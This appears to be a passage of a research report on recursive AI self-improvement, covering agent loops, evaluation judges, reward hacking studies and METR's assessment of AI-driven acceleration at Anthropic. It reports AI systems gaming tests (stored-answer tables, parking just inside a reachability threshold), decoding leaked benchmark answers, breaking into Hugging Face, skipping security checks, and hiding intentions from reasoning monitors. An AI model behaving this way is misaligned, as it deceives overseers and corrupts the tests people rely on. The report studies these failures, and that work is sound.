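
### Whether the better agent was a better improver

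In the main run, the human-designed agent did every rewrite of the research agent, using the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. The human-designed agent itself stayed the same while the research agent got better. For progress to accelerate, the improved agents would also have to be better at making improvements.

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved agent is better at making further improvements. They had the agent from step 47 rewrite a copy of itself and, for comparison, had the human-designed agent rewrite the same starting agent. Each did three runs of 50 steps. The average final score was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive. The main run had also gone from the same agent to 0.778 in 38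 steps. So there is no sign yet that one generation of this system speeds up the next.

More runs might settle the question, but they would be very expensive. Srikanth and colleagues also warn that chance affects both loops, so one lucky score could let a worse agent determine the next round's starting code. The agents have become hard to understand, and some of their parts may do nothing.

### 123 rounds and no condiments in the fridge

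Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, describes a loop that kept improving on its own tests but never completed its main task. AI agents wrote all the software for a simulated kitchen robot, which had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, a task of about 15 steps. After each failure, an agent looked at pictures of what had gone wrong and either changed the code or asked for a new vision or planning model. People could repair the tests but not write robot code. In 123 rounds over several weeks, the loop accepted 57 changes, but the robot failed the fridge task in all 486 completed attempts.

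The loop started well. The robot couldn't see the condiments, and the agents first tried to improve the choice among the objects it could see. After a person corrected the test to report that the target was not visible, the agents asked for a model that could plan where to look, found a bug in that model and built a search skill. By round 16, the robot looked around for things it couldn't see.

Identifying the top shelf was harder because the robot's vision software could find shelves but could not tell which one was on top. The agents added geometric rules to compensate, until the code for this skill was about 3,000 lines long and had 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts to fix the problem in two recorded scenes, the rules worked every time in one scene and never in the other. A small model that interprets images and language together identified the shelf correctly in all four pictures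 that Wang tried, but the agents kept asking for repairs to the old model instead of a different kind. After a person suggested the alternative, the agents built several models of the new kind, but the robot's software never used them. The agents had got stuck in an ordinary way, because small changes to their current design did not lead to the better one.

The length of the task made things worse. In the later rounds, 57% of attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step and fewer than 1% got through five steps. The agents therefore learned mostly about the beginning, and 51 of the 57 accepted changes concerned perception. Improving a later step hardly affected the result. Suppose the robot reaches the grasping step in 5% of attempts and finishes the task after 5% of successful grasps. Raising the grasp's success rate by 40 percentage points then raises the whole task's success rate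 by 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice in a few dozen attempts.

The agents also found shortcuts. For much of the run, a test counted any object within 0.85 meters of the arm's base as reachable. The agents learned to park the robot almost exactly that far from the object, which it then failed to grasp. In another part of the run, the loop accepted 22 changes that had made no difference in new scenes.

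However, shortcuts were not the main reason for the final stall. In the last 20 rounds, three of the four fridge scenes failed every time because the robot could not find the top shelf. Wang mostly blames what surrounded the agents, including the tests and the loop's memory. For example, the memory listed uninvestigated requests for new models as failures, so the agents stopped pursuing them. People made 113 repairs to the tests, memory and instructions, about twice the number of changes the loop accepted.

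The experiment complicates the view that AI will keep improving wherever success is easy to check. It is easy to see whether the mustard is on the top shelf, but a score that is always zero gives a search no direction, like one of Minsky's mesas. The loop therefore had to rely on tests of the separate steps, and those tests were much easier to get wrong.

This was a single run in one simulated kitchen, and both the AI models and the tests changed during it. Wang can't say whether a different agent or more computing power would have succeeded.

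### When every change looks like progress

In the robot's case, anyone could see that the main task was failing. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied loops that had no such warning. Their agent did not improve itself. It edited a website to get more people to sign up, and a simulation of users determined how many did. The experiment compared three ways of deciding which edits to keep, with three runs of six edits for each:

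| Who decided | Share of kept edits that did not help | Highest number of sign-ups | Final number of sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger AI judge that could not see sign-ups | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| A program that could see sign-ups | 0%, by design | 113 | 113 |

The agent described all 54 of its edits as improvements, but 56% of them left sign-ups unchanged or reduced them. All the loops began with about 33 sign-ups and made large gains in the first round. The agent that judged its own work recorded six improvements in a row, but it later lost part of its gains because it ran out of obvious improvements and kept adding plausible features that put users off.

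The stronger judge read the whole website and every edit, with instructions to be critical. It still rejected 38% of the edits that helped. But when Park and Choi gave it a task with five requirements it could check on the page, it accepted no useless edits. They conclude that it failed because it lacked information, not because its judgment was poor.

This was a small pilot, and the size of the gaps depends on how its designers programmed the simulated users. Counting sign-ups was also an imperfect test, because sign-ups rose when the agent removed email verification, and on a real site some of the new accounts might have been fake. A rule that accepts only immediate gains would also have rejected the two weaker versions that led to the best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

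Even a measurable target does not prevent cheating. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on supervising stronger models, Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap, but some of them gamed their scores. AIDE² also had a good overall result alongside attempts to cheat, so finding cheating in a loop does not show that it has stopped making progress.

### From tooling to training

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) distinguishes changes to an agent's tooling from changes to the model itself. An intelligence explosion would probably need both, and results from tooling may not apply to training for several reasons.

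AIDE² tested a new rewrite about every two hours, but training a leading model takes much longer. If each round meant training one for three months, 99 rounds in a row would take almost 25 years. A company would instead try its ideas on small models and use the best ideas in a large model. This approach depends on the results carrying over, and the method that Anthropic's agents found did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's large models.

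Gains from better tooling can also level off sooner, because tooling can only help a model use the abilities it has. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with better tooling outscored Claude Fable 5, a far stronger model, with the original tooling. On MLE-Bench, however, Srikanth and colleagues found that Fable 5 did about equally well with the original tooling and the better tooling. A loop that levels off while the model stays the same may start improving again when someone trains a better model, so a stall in one of these experiments is weak evidence for a stall in AI research as a whole.

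Cheating could be harder to detect and undo when a model learns it in training. A person who reads the code can see that an agent has removed a marker, and can put it back. If training teaches a model to cheat, the habit is spread across billions of weights that nobody can read like code, and the model may carry it into every later task, including the design of its successor. Reward hacking fell in AIDE² because of changes that people could inspect, and it may not fall when the model itself changes.

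### Testing the improver

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked how well researchers support their claims about recursive self-improvement. They searched for papers that use the phrase and found 114 that reported an experiment with an improving system, 90 of which described their own system as recursively self-improving. Of those 90 papers, 60% reported testing the final system on tasks that had not been used to select it, and only 22% reported running the whole process at least twice and testing the results.

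Even fewer studies properly tested whether their system had become better at making improvements. Of the 26 that claimed it had, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four gave an earlier and a later version of the improver the same starting system to improve and the same budget.

The starting system matters because some systems are easier to improve than others. If an early improver adds 10 points to one agent and a later improver adds 80 points to another, the later one looks eight times as good. But if the second agent had an obvious, easily fixed flaw, the early improver might have added 80 points to it too. In an ordinary run, the improver and the system it works on change together, so more rounds of the same run can't show whether the improver got better or the system was easier to improve. Srikanth and colleagues' comparison of their two improvers does separate these explanations,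 which makes it valuable even though the result was inconclusive.

The true figures may be worse. An AI assistant did the first round of classification and agreed with the final human decisions on only 81% of the items in a random sample. In that sample, Chen and colleagues found that 45% of the studies that called their systems recursively self-improving used separate test tasks, and 14% tested repeated runs.

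Repeated runs and separate tasks are important because luck can look like progress. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a loop tests 99 changes that make no difference, and scores vary at random, it will accept about four of them on average, and its best score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. AIDE² accepted seven of 99, which is not far above four. The timing of those changes is stronger evidence of improvement, because chance produces fewer new best scores as a run goes on. By the same calculation, chance would produce between one and two accepted changes from step 25 onward, and AIDE² had five. The strongest evidence that its agents improved is still their performance on the four benchmarks that had no influence on the selection.

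## Whether tests can keep ahead of the systems they judge

In the growth equations, wasting a constant share of improvements on shortcuts only delays progress, but progress can stop if that share rises with capability. Reward hacking became less common as the agents in AIDE² improved, but they all used the same underlying model. Comparisons between models of different ability give mixed results.

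### How often more capable models cheat

An early study showed that greater ability can make a flawed test more harmful. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game, using nine scoring rules that were each slightly wrong. In five of the nine, training on the flawed score led to poor performance on the real task. In four of those five, performance on the real task dropped suddenly as the agents became more capable.

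An agent controlled a car joining a busy highway. The aim was to shorten everyone's journey, but the agent was scored on the traffic's average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, which kept the traffic moving quickly and raised the score, but the people in the stopped car never arrived. The researchers could not have foreseen this from the small networks' behavior. But in a version of an Atari game that rewarded staying alive without shooting, larger agents did better by both the flawed score and the real one.

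Evidence about recent models is also divided. Rogero (2026) reviewed it in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same trend, except for Anthropic's Claude models. A third study, SpecBench, found that more capable models generally cheated less.

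According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. Cursor had an AI auditor examine Claude Opus 4.8's work on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. The auditor judged that the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of its successes.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that cheating on five benchmarks generally rose from one model release to the next, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models did not all have the same access to the internet or to a project's history, where answers are often available, so differences in opportunity to cheat may explain part of this pattern. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of this research, advises against combining such cheating rates or using them to infer a general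 effect of model size.

One explanation for the mixed results is that models cheat most when they can find a shortcut but can't do the task properly. Very weak models may not manage even the shortcut. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to cheat 8% of the time, while models with 7 or 8 billion did so 45% to 50% of the time. Beyond that point, greater ability can reduce the need to cheat. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that on hard science questions, weaker models were much more likely to take a shortcut when they were stuck, but the stronger models' shortcuts more often produced answers that the benchmark marked correct.

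If this explanation is right, a more capable AI will cheat less on the same tasks but may start again on harder ones. Rogero cites two studies that found this pattern. In an intelligence explosion, each round requires improvements that the previous system could not make. The tasks would therefore get harder as the AI became more capable, and it might get stuck just as often as before.

### Longer programs, wider gaps

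*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of ability and task size separately. Coding agents had to write 30 programs, ranging from a small tool for reading data files to an entire operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature by itself. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the written instructions required. An honest solution should pass both sets, so Zhao and colleagues used the difference between the two scores to measure reward hacking.

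Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. More capable models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. The gap also grew with program size. It was at most 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines but reached 100 for programs over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, although length predicted the gap only loosely.

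At that rate, doubling the length of a program adds about eight points to the gap in bad cases. If developers gave each new generation of models programs twice as long, each generation would have to cut the gap by eight points just to stay level. SpecBench can't show whether they will, because it compared models released at about the same time, and the strongest of them, such as Claude Opus 4.6, are now several releases old.

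One run closely resembled the invented coding system with 100 stored answers. An agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. It first wrote a real one, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table that recognized each visible test and printed a stored result. The search kept the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

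Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, the agent wrote a program whose parts worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records couldn't use the results of the code for joining tables. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. They suggest that more tests help when a capable agent doesn't know what the developer wants, but may not help when the work is too hard for the agent.

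### Cheating that gets past the reviewer

Cheating wastes a round only if reviewers accept the result, so detection matters as much as frequency. Suppose an AI cheats in 40 of every 100 proposals and reviewers catch 90% of the cheats. They accept 60 honest proposals and 4 cheats, so about 6% of accepted improvements are cheats. If a later AI cheats half as often but reviewers catch only 50% of its cheats, they accept 80 honest proposals and 10 cheats, and the share rises to about 11%.

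Rogero finds clearer evidence that cheating is becoming more sophisticated than that it is becoming more common. In an older example, a simulated boat drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing its race. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the encoded answers online and decoded them. This worked twice and failed sixteen times. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their own tests. Before that, the models had misused one of OpenAI's internal systems for over two months, and the company noticed only when the system crashed.

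Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives reviewers another way to catch cheating. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of the cheating came with an explicit justification. But when developers include a monitor of this reasoning in the training reward, models can learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

Dramatic cheating can be easier to find than subtler flaws. Anyone who opened the 2,900-line table would see that it was not a compiler. The database program would be harder to reject, because its code was reasonable and did most of what the developer had asked for. An AI may produce many such flaws without intending to deceive, so looking for bad intentions in its reasoning would not reveal them.

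### What a test without loopholes would require

Developers could stop worrying about detection if they had a test that no system could exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call a test unhackable if raising the score can never reduce real performance. If *S* is the score and *V* is the true value, a test is hackable when there are two possible behaviors, *a* and *b*, such that:

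*S*(*a*) < *S*(*b*) but *V*(*a*) > *V*(*b*)

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A test that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A test that counts the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it never scores a worse result above a better one. At most, it gives them the same score.

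This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. Its average score is 0.9 and its average true value is 1.9. If it instead always cleans only the attic, its score rises to 1 and its true value falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, a test is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviors exactly as the true goal does, or if either the test or the goal gives every behavior the same value. Considering only behaviors with scores close to the maximum doesn't help. But if the system must choose from a finite list of behaviors, some imperfect but unhackable test always exists.

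Language models choose their outputs by probability, and training adjusts those probabilities in very small steps, so developers should expect almost any imperfect test to be hackable. But a hackable test may still work well in practice, because the definition counts every pair of behaviors that the test ranks in the wrong order, including pairs that no search would ever encounter. A robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would do more good than one that washed them, yet it would score lower on a dishwashing test. This makes the test hackable, but it is no reason to distrust the test for choosing a robot to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this reason, and suggest that later work consider how likely a search is to find each behavior.

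### A program that does the opposite

The checker in *The Self-Improvement Problem* is designed to measure exactly the right thing, and it still makes mistakes. The proof by Moser and colleagues allows any program as a candidate, including programs that run the checker.

Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and prints "1", and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. Suppose also that a candidate replacement runs the checker on its own code, then prints "0" if the checker accepts it and "1" if the checker rejects it. (A standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.) The checker must either accept a program that is no better than the current one or reject a real improvement, so every checker is wrong about at least one candidate.

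Moser and colleagues also show that no search program can always find an improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, even if it doesn't have to judge every proposal correctly and can read the code that generates the list. They put a contrary candidate first and fill the rest of the list with copies of the current program. The candidate prints "0" if the search selects it and "1" if it doesn't, so the search either gains nothing by selecting it or misses the only improvement by passing over it. Randomness doesn't help either. If a checker made random choices and was right at least two-thirds of the time about every candidate, a second program could work through all its possible choices and always be right, which the theorem rules out.

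These are worst-case results. No program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop, yet programmers still test software successfully. Moser and colleagues say that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement. A process would stall only if its checker missed nearly all the available improvements, not just a few strange ones. Time limits also defeat the contrary candidate. If a checker runs every candidate for a fixed time, the whole check takes longer than that, so a candidate that tries to run the checker runs out of time and scores 0.

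A simpler result in the same paper is more relevant to practice. For example, a program might be able to do all ten tasks in a benchmark but be too slow to earn any points within the time limit. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks it can do has fallen from ten to five. This happens without any of the programs trying to fool the checker. As in Demski's account of slow feedback, the process keeps changes that soon look good and misses damage that takes longer to see. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

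### Judging a more capable system

A longer time limit helps only if the tester can recognize good work. This makes it difficult to test intelligence above one's own level, a problem Yampolskiy considers unsolved. He notes that research on testing for intelligence beyond that of any naturally occurring human has barely begun. He also cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who worried about changes to the parts of a system that direct everything else, because no higher part exists to judge those changes.

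The problem does not arise where the result is easy to judge, even if the method is beyond the judge. A beginner at chess can't explain why a grandmaster's moves are good but can see who won. An engineer who couldn't have designed a faster chip can still time it. The difficulty is greatest where someone has to understand the work to know whether it is good, as with a plan for the next five years of research.

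A self-improving AI might only need to judge systems slightly more capable than itself. Each generation could test the next, which would then write harder tests for its successor. This would work if each judge corrected more errors than it introduced. Otherwise, errors could build up over generations, as Yampolskiy feared.

### Letting the judge improve too

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose agents and judges improve together. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system divides its search into periods. Within each period, the same unchanging AI judge grades all the agents' work, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the system develops rival judges.

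At the end of the period, the system tests the current judge and its rivals on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. The agents cannot influence these answers. A rival replaces the current judge only if it does better on these examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old judge, because an agent that scored well under a lenient judge might not do so under a stricter one.

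Iacob and colleagues compared this system with a similar search whose evaluation never changed. The table gives the best agent from each:

| Measure | Fixed evaluation | Improving judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE programming tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot programming tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Research papers accepted by a panel of AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Average grade for mathematical proofs, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

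The programming results are the most convincing, because ordinary tests measured final performance on tasks kept out of the search. On DeepSWE, the search with fixed evaluation stopped finding better agents, while the other search kept finding them. An AI judge was useful there even though the benchmark already had good tests.

The other results are less certain. No human reviewer saw the AI-written papers, so the higher acceptance rate shows only that AI reviewers rated them higher. The improvement in proofs required about four times as much computation as the fixed search. A human-designed prover also produced more proofs with full marks, 55.0% against 48.3%. In both cases, the judge was checked against known answers, but nothing outside the system checked the papers or proofs during the search. A judge can match human judgments of existing papers and still misjudge a new kind of paper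 that an AI has written to score well with it.

Iacob and colleagues found a bias of this sort in the reviewer from the fixed search, which accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. They therefore collected the AI-written papers that earlier judges had accepted and rewarded later judges for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still made the right decision on 80% of the papers with known outcomes. But the method assumes that the AI-written papers deserved to be rejected, which nobody had checked.

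### More convincing, no more correct

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows what can happen when a judge is not checked against an outside standard. A small language model answered school mathematics questions, judged its own answers and trained on the ones it preferred. Zhou withheld the correct answers from both the model and the judge, and used them only for measurement. Over two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

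Accuracy was so low because Zhou prevented the model from reasoning before it answered, to test what happens on tasks it finds hard. When a similar model could reason, it got about 84% right before training, and the gap between accepted and correct answers was only about nine points after training. The difference arises because the judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so if *p* is the share of correct answers, the gap can't exceed 1 − *p*. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, where self-improving AI would have to work.

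Adding more judges did not solve the problem. Zhou showed the trained model's answers to models from three different families and counted an answer as passing only if all three accepted it. More than half of the wrong answers still passed. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three judges, 73% of the wrong answers passed, and a larger model that was not used in the training also accepted wrong answers more often. This is a reason to be cautious about the AI-written papers in the Red Queen experiment, since a panel of AI reviewers may share the same weaknesses.

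When Zhou had the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was grading, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to about 1%. The judge could already solve the problems, but seeing a plausible answer first had misled it. Using independent answers as the training reward also kept the judge from becoming more lenient, though it did not make the model more accurate.

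Having a judge solve the problem first helps only if the judge can do the task. The judge in the mathematics experiment could solve 93% of the questions when it was allowed to reason. On harder programming problems, the smallest judge did worse when it had to commit to its own solution first, because that solution was usually wrong. Independent answers therefore protect an AI's tests on tasks up to roughly the judge's own level, and Yampolskiy's problem arises on tasks above that level.

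### When an outside standard is available

A good outside standard has to give a result soon enough to guide the next round, and the system it judges must not be able to influence it. Much of AI research has such standards. Developers can time a chip, calculate the cost of running a model or measure how well it predicts text that was not in its training data. These tests can work for systems more capable than the people who wrote the tests. Choosing a direction for research, like choosing a business strategy, has no quick test.

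Human judgments are available for many other subjects, but they become less useful as AI passes human ability. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human decisions may limit how good a judge can become. Developers also need a continuing supply of new hidden examples, because each time a process uses them to choose a system, it reveals a little about them.

AI can help to create that supply. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for better sets of software tests. On one coding agent, its tests caught 59.9% of the changes that altered the agent's behavior, compared with 25.3% for the project's existing tests. Only 4% of harmless changes set off a false alarm. This result supports the hope that tests can improve along with the systems they judge, at least in software, where running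 the program shows whether its behavior has changed.

Replacing a bad test may not undo what the process has already learned from it. Pu and colleagues also report an experiment in which one agent rewrote the instructions of another. Some benchmark tasks used a kind of security certificate that normally causes a warning, so the first agent added a permanent instruction to skip the security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks. They continued to do so after the researchers switched to a clean benchmark, because nothing in the new tests prompted the instruction's removal.

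## What progress at the AI companies shows

The leading AI companies are by far the largest real case of AI helping to build better AI. If they are in a real climb, their test scores and the results that no benchmark measures, such as discoveries and useful products, should both be rising faster. In an ordinary plateau, both would flatten. In a hidden stall, the scores would keep rising while the other results fell behind.

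### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. The scores included those of unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's public models for its analysis.

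Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The part of the evidence that METR could publish relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale.

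| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one year, at 1.9 times the old pace. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

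Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with progress otherwise at its old pace. The newer, unreleased models make a lasting speed-up more plausible. However, Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

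METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but staff saw early signs that it might soon.

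*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an imminent ceiling, but weaker evidence against traps, because a shortage of chips or data is much easier to see than a gradual rise in the share of improvements that only raise scores.

### What outsiders cannot check

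Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the removals made the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other companies go faster.

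There were other complications. Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety research. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that donations fund METR. But METR also depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions.

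Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version, according to Brinsa, had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated that one of its indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

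The estimate could still describe scores that are rising faster than ability. If every gain before October 2025 was real, and ability kept improving at its old pace while scores rose 1.9 times as fast, then about 47% of the later score gains reflected no gain in ability. If that was already true of a tenth of the earlier gains, the later share would have to be about 53%. A rise that large is possible, given how often some models cheat on programming benchmarks, but it would have to affect a whole collection of tests at once. At the all-developer figure of 1.4, a rise from zero to 29% would be enough to explain the faster scores.

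According to METR, models are also getting close to full marks on the benchmarks Anthropic uses, which leaves those tests less room to measure further improvement. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

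Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets if its overall progress is twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Before its stock-market launch, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on the assessment, Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

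She then works out how much AI must be helping researchers. A model's capability depends on computing power as well as software, and AI's help with research speeds up only the software. If software accounted for half of earlier progress, it must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that researchers and experiments matter equally, so if experimental computing power stays the same, software progress is proportional to the square root of research labor. Tripling software progress therefore takes nine times the labor.

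Cotra's range at this step is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because Anthropic has been going faster for months and has used up the easier ideas sooner. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her estimate, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and people can feel much more productive without improving models that much faster.

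The result depends heavily on the first number. The next table applies Cotra's method to METR's other figures, again assuming that half of earlier progress came from software, and that AI caused the entire speed-up. It leaves out her adjustment for using up the easier ideas.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
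| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

Each of these figures fits some reasonable analysis of the benchmark scores, so the assessment can't show whether AI is making researchers slightly faster or more than twenty times as fast. The redacted evidence may narrow the range, but only METR and Anthropic can judge whether it does.

Cotra writes that if better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces better AI, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project also brought its forecasts forward after reading the assessment. The naive extrapolation depends on the gains compounding, which METR's estimate does not establish. A company could gain a great deal from its first good AI research assistants and much less from the next generation. In AIDE², the improved agent was no better than the human-designed one at producing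 further improvements. However, the underlying model in AIDE² never changed, while the one at Anthropic does.

### Discoveries outside the companies

Public discoveries are less closely tied to the companies' tests. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected records from computer security, mathematics and algorithm design to check whether the pace of discovery changed around January 2026.

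The change was sharpest in security. The table counts the flaws that developers disclosed in four sets of software:

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 (June 24) |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 (August 5) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) |

AI systems or AI security companies received credit for much of the increase in cURL and OpenSSL flaws, but for only 1.3% of Microsoft's flaws in 2026. In cURL, the share of low-severity flaws fell from seven of nine to 22 of 36, which suggests that people didn't pad the total there with trivial reports, though the flaws credited to AI were more often minor than the rest. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly. In one database it rose by 10% in half a year, while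 the number of known flaws rose by 45%. This gap may close, because attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

In mathematics, combinatorics papers submitted to the preprint site arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but not every paper contains a discovery. METR preferred to count solutions to problems from established lists. By August, AI had helped solve three such problems in 2026, which METR called weak evidence of acceleration. AI has since proved much more famous results, so the August count is out of date.

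METR found no clear acceleration in a third area, the improvement of algorithms, which is closest to AI research. In the nanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. AI produced five of the recorded improvements, a fairly small share of the total. An AI system also cut the record time for training an image-recognition program by about 23%, which was not unusual by historical standards. A later, faster entry has not been accepted, and there are concerns that it games the rules. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate.

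This fits poorly with the view that AI will improve quickly wherever results are easy to check. Speedruns can be timed and chess programs can be tested over thousands of games, yet progress had not accelerated sharply in either. METR calls the result somewhat puzzling. People may have spent more money on finding security flaws than on improving these algorithms, or the remaining improvements may be unusually hard to find. AI companies may also be keeping such discoveries secret, in which case the public record omits the research most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

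One of METR's seven series, on matrix multiplication, has jumped since August. The work of multiplying two tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, grows as *n* to some power when *n* is very large. Six improvements after 2010 lowered the best known power by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI then lowered it to exactly 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large. The search was not near its limit, though it had looked almost exhausted for decades. Because the result is about extremely large tables, it does not necessarily make AI cheaper to train.

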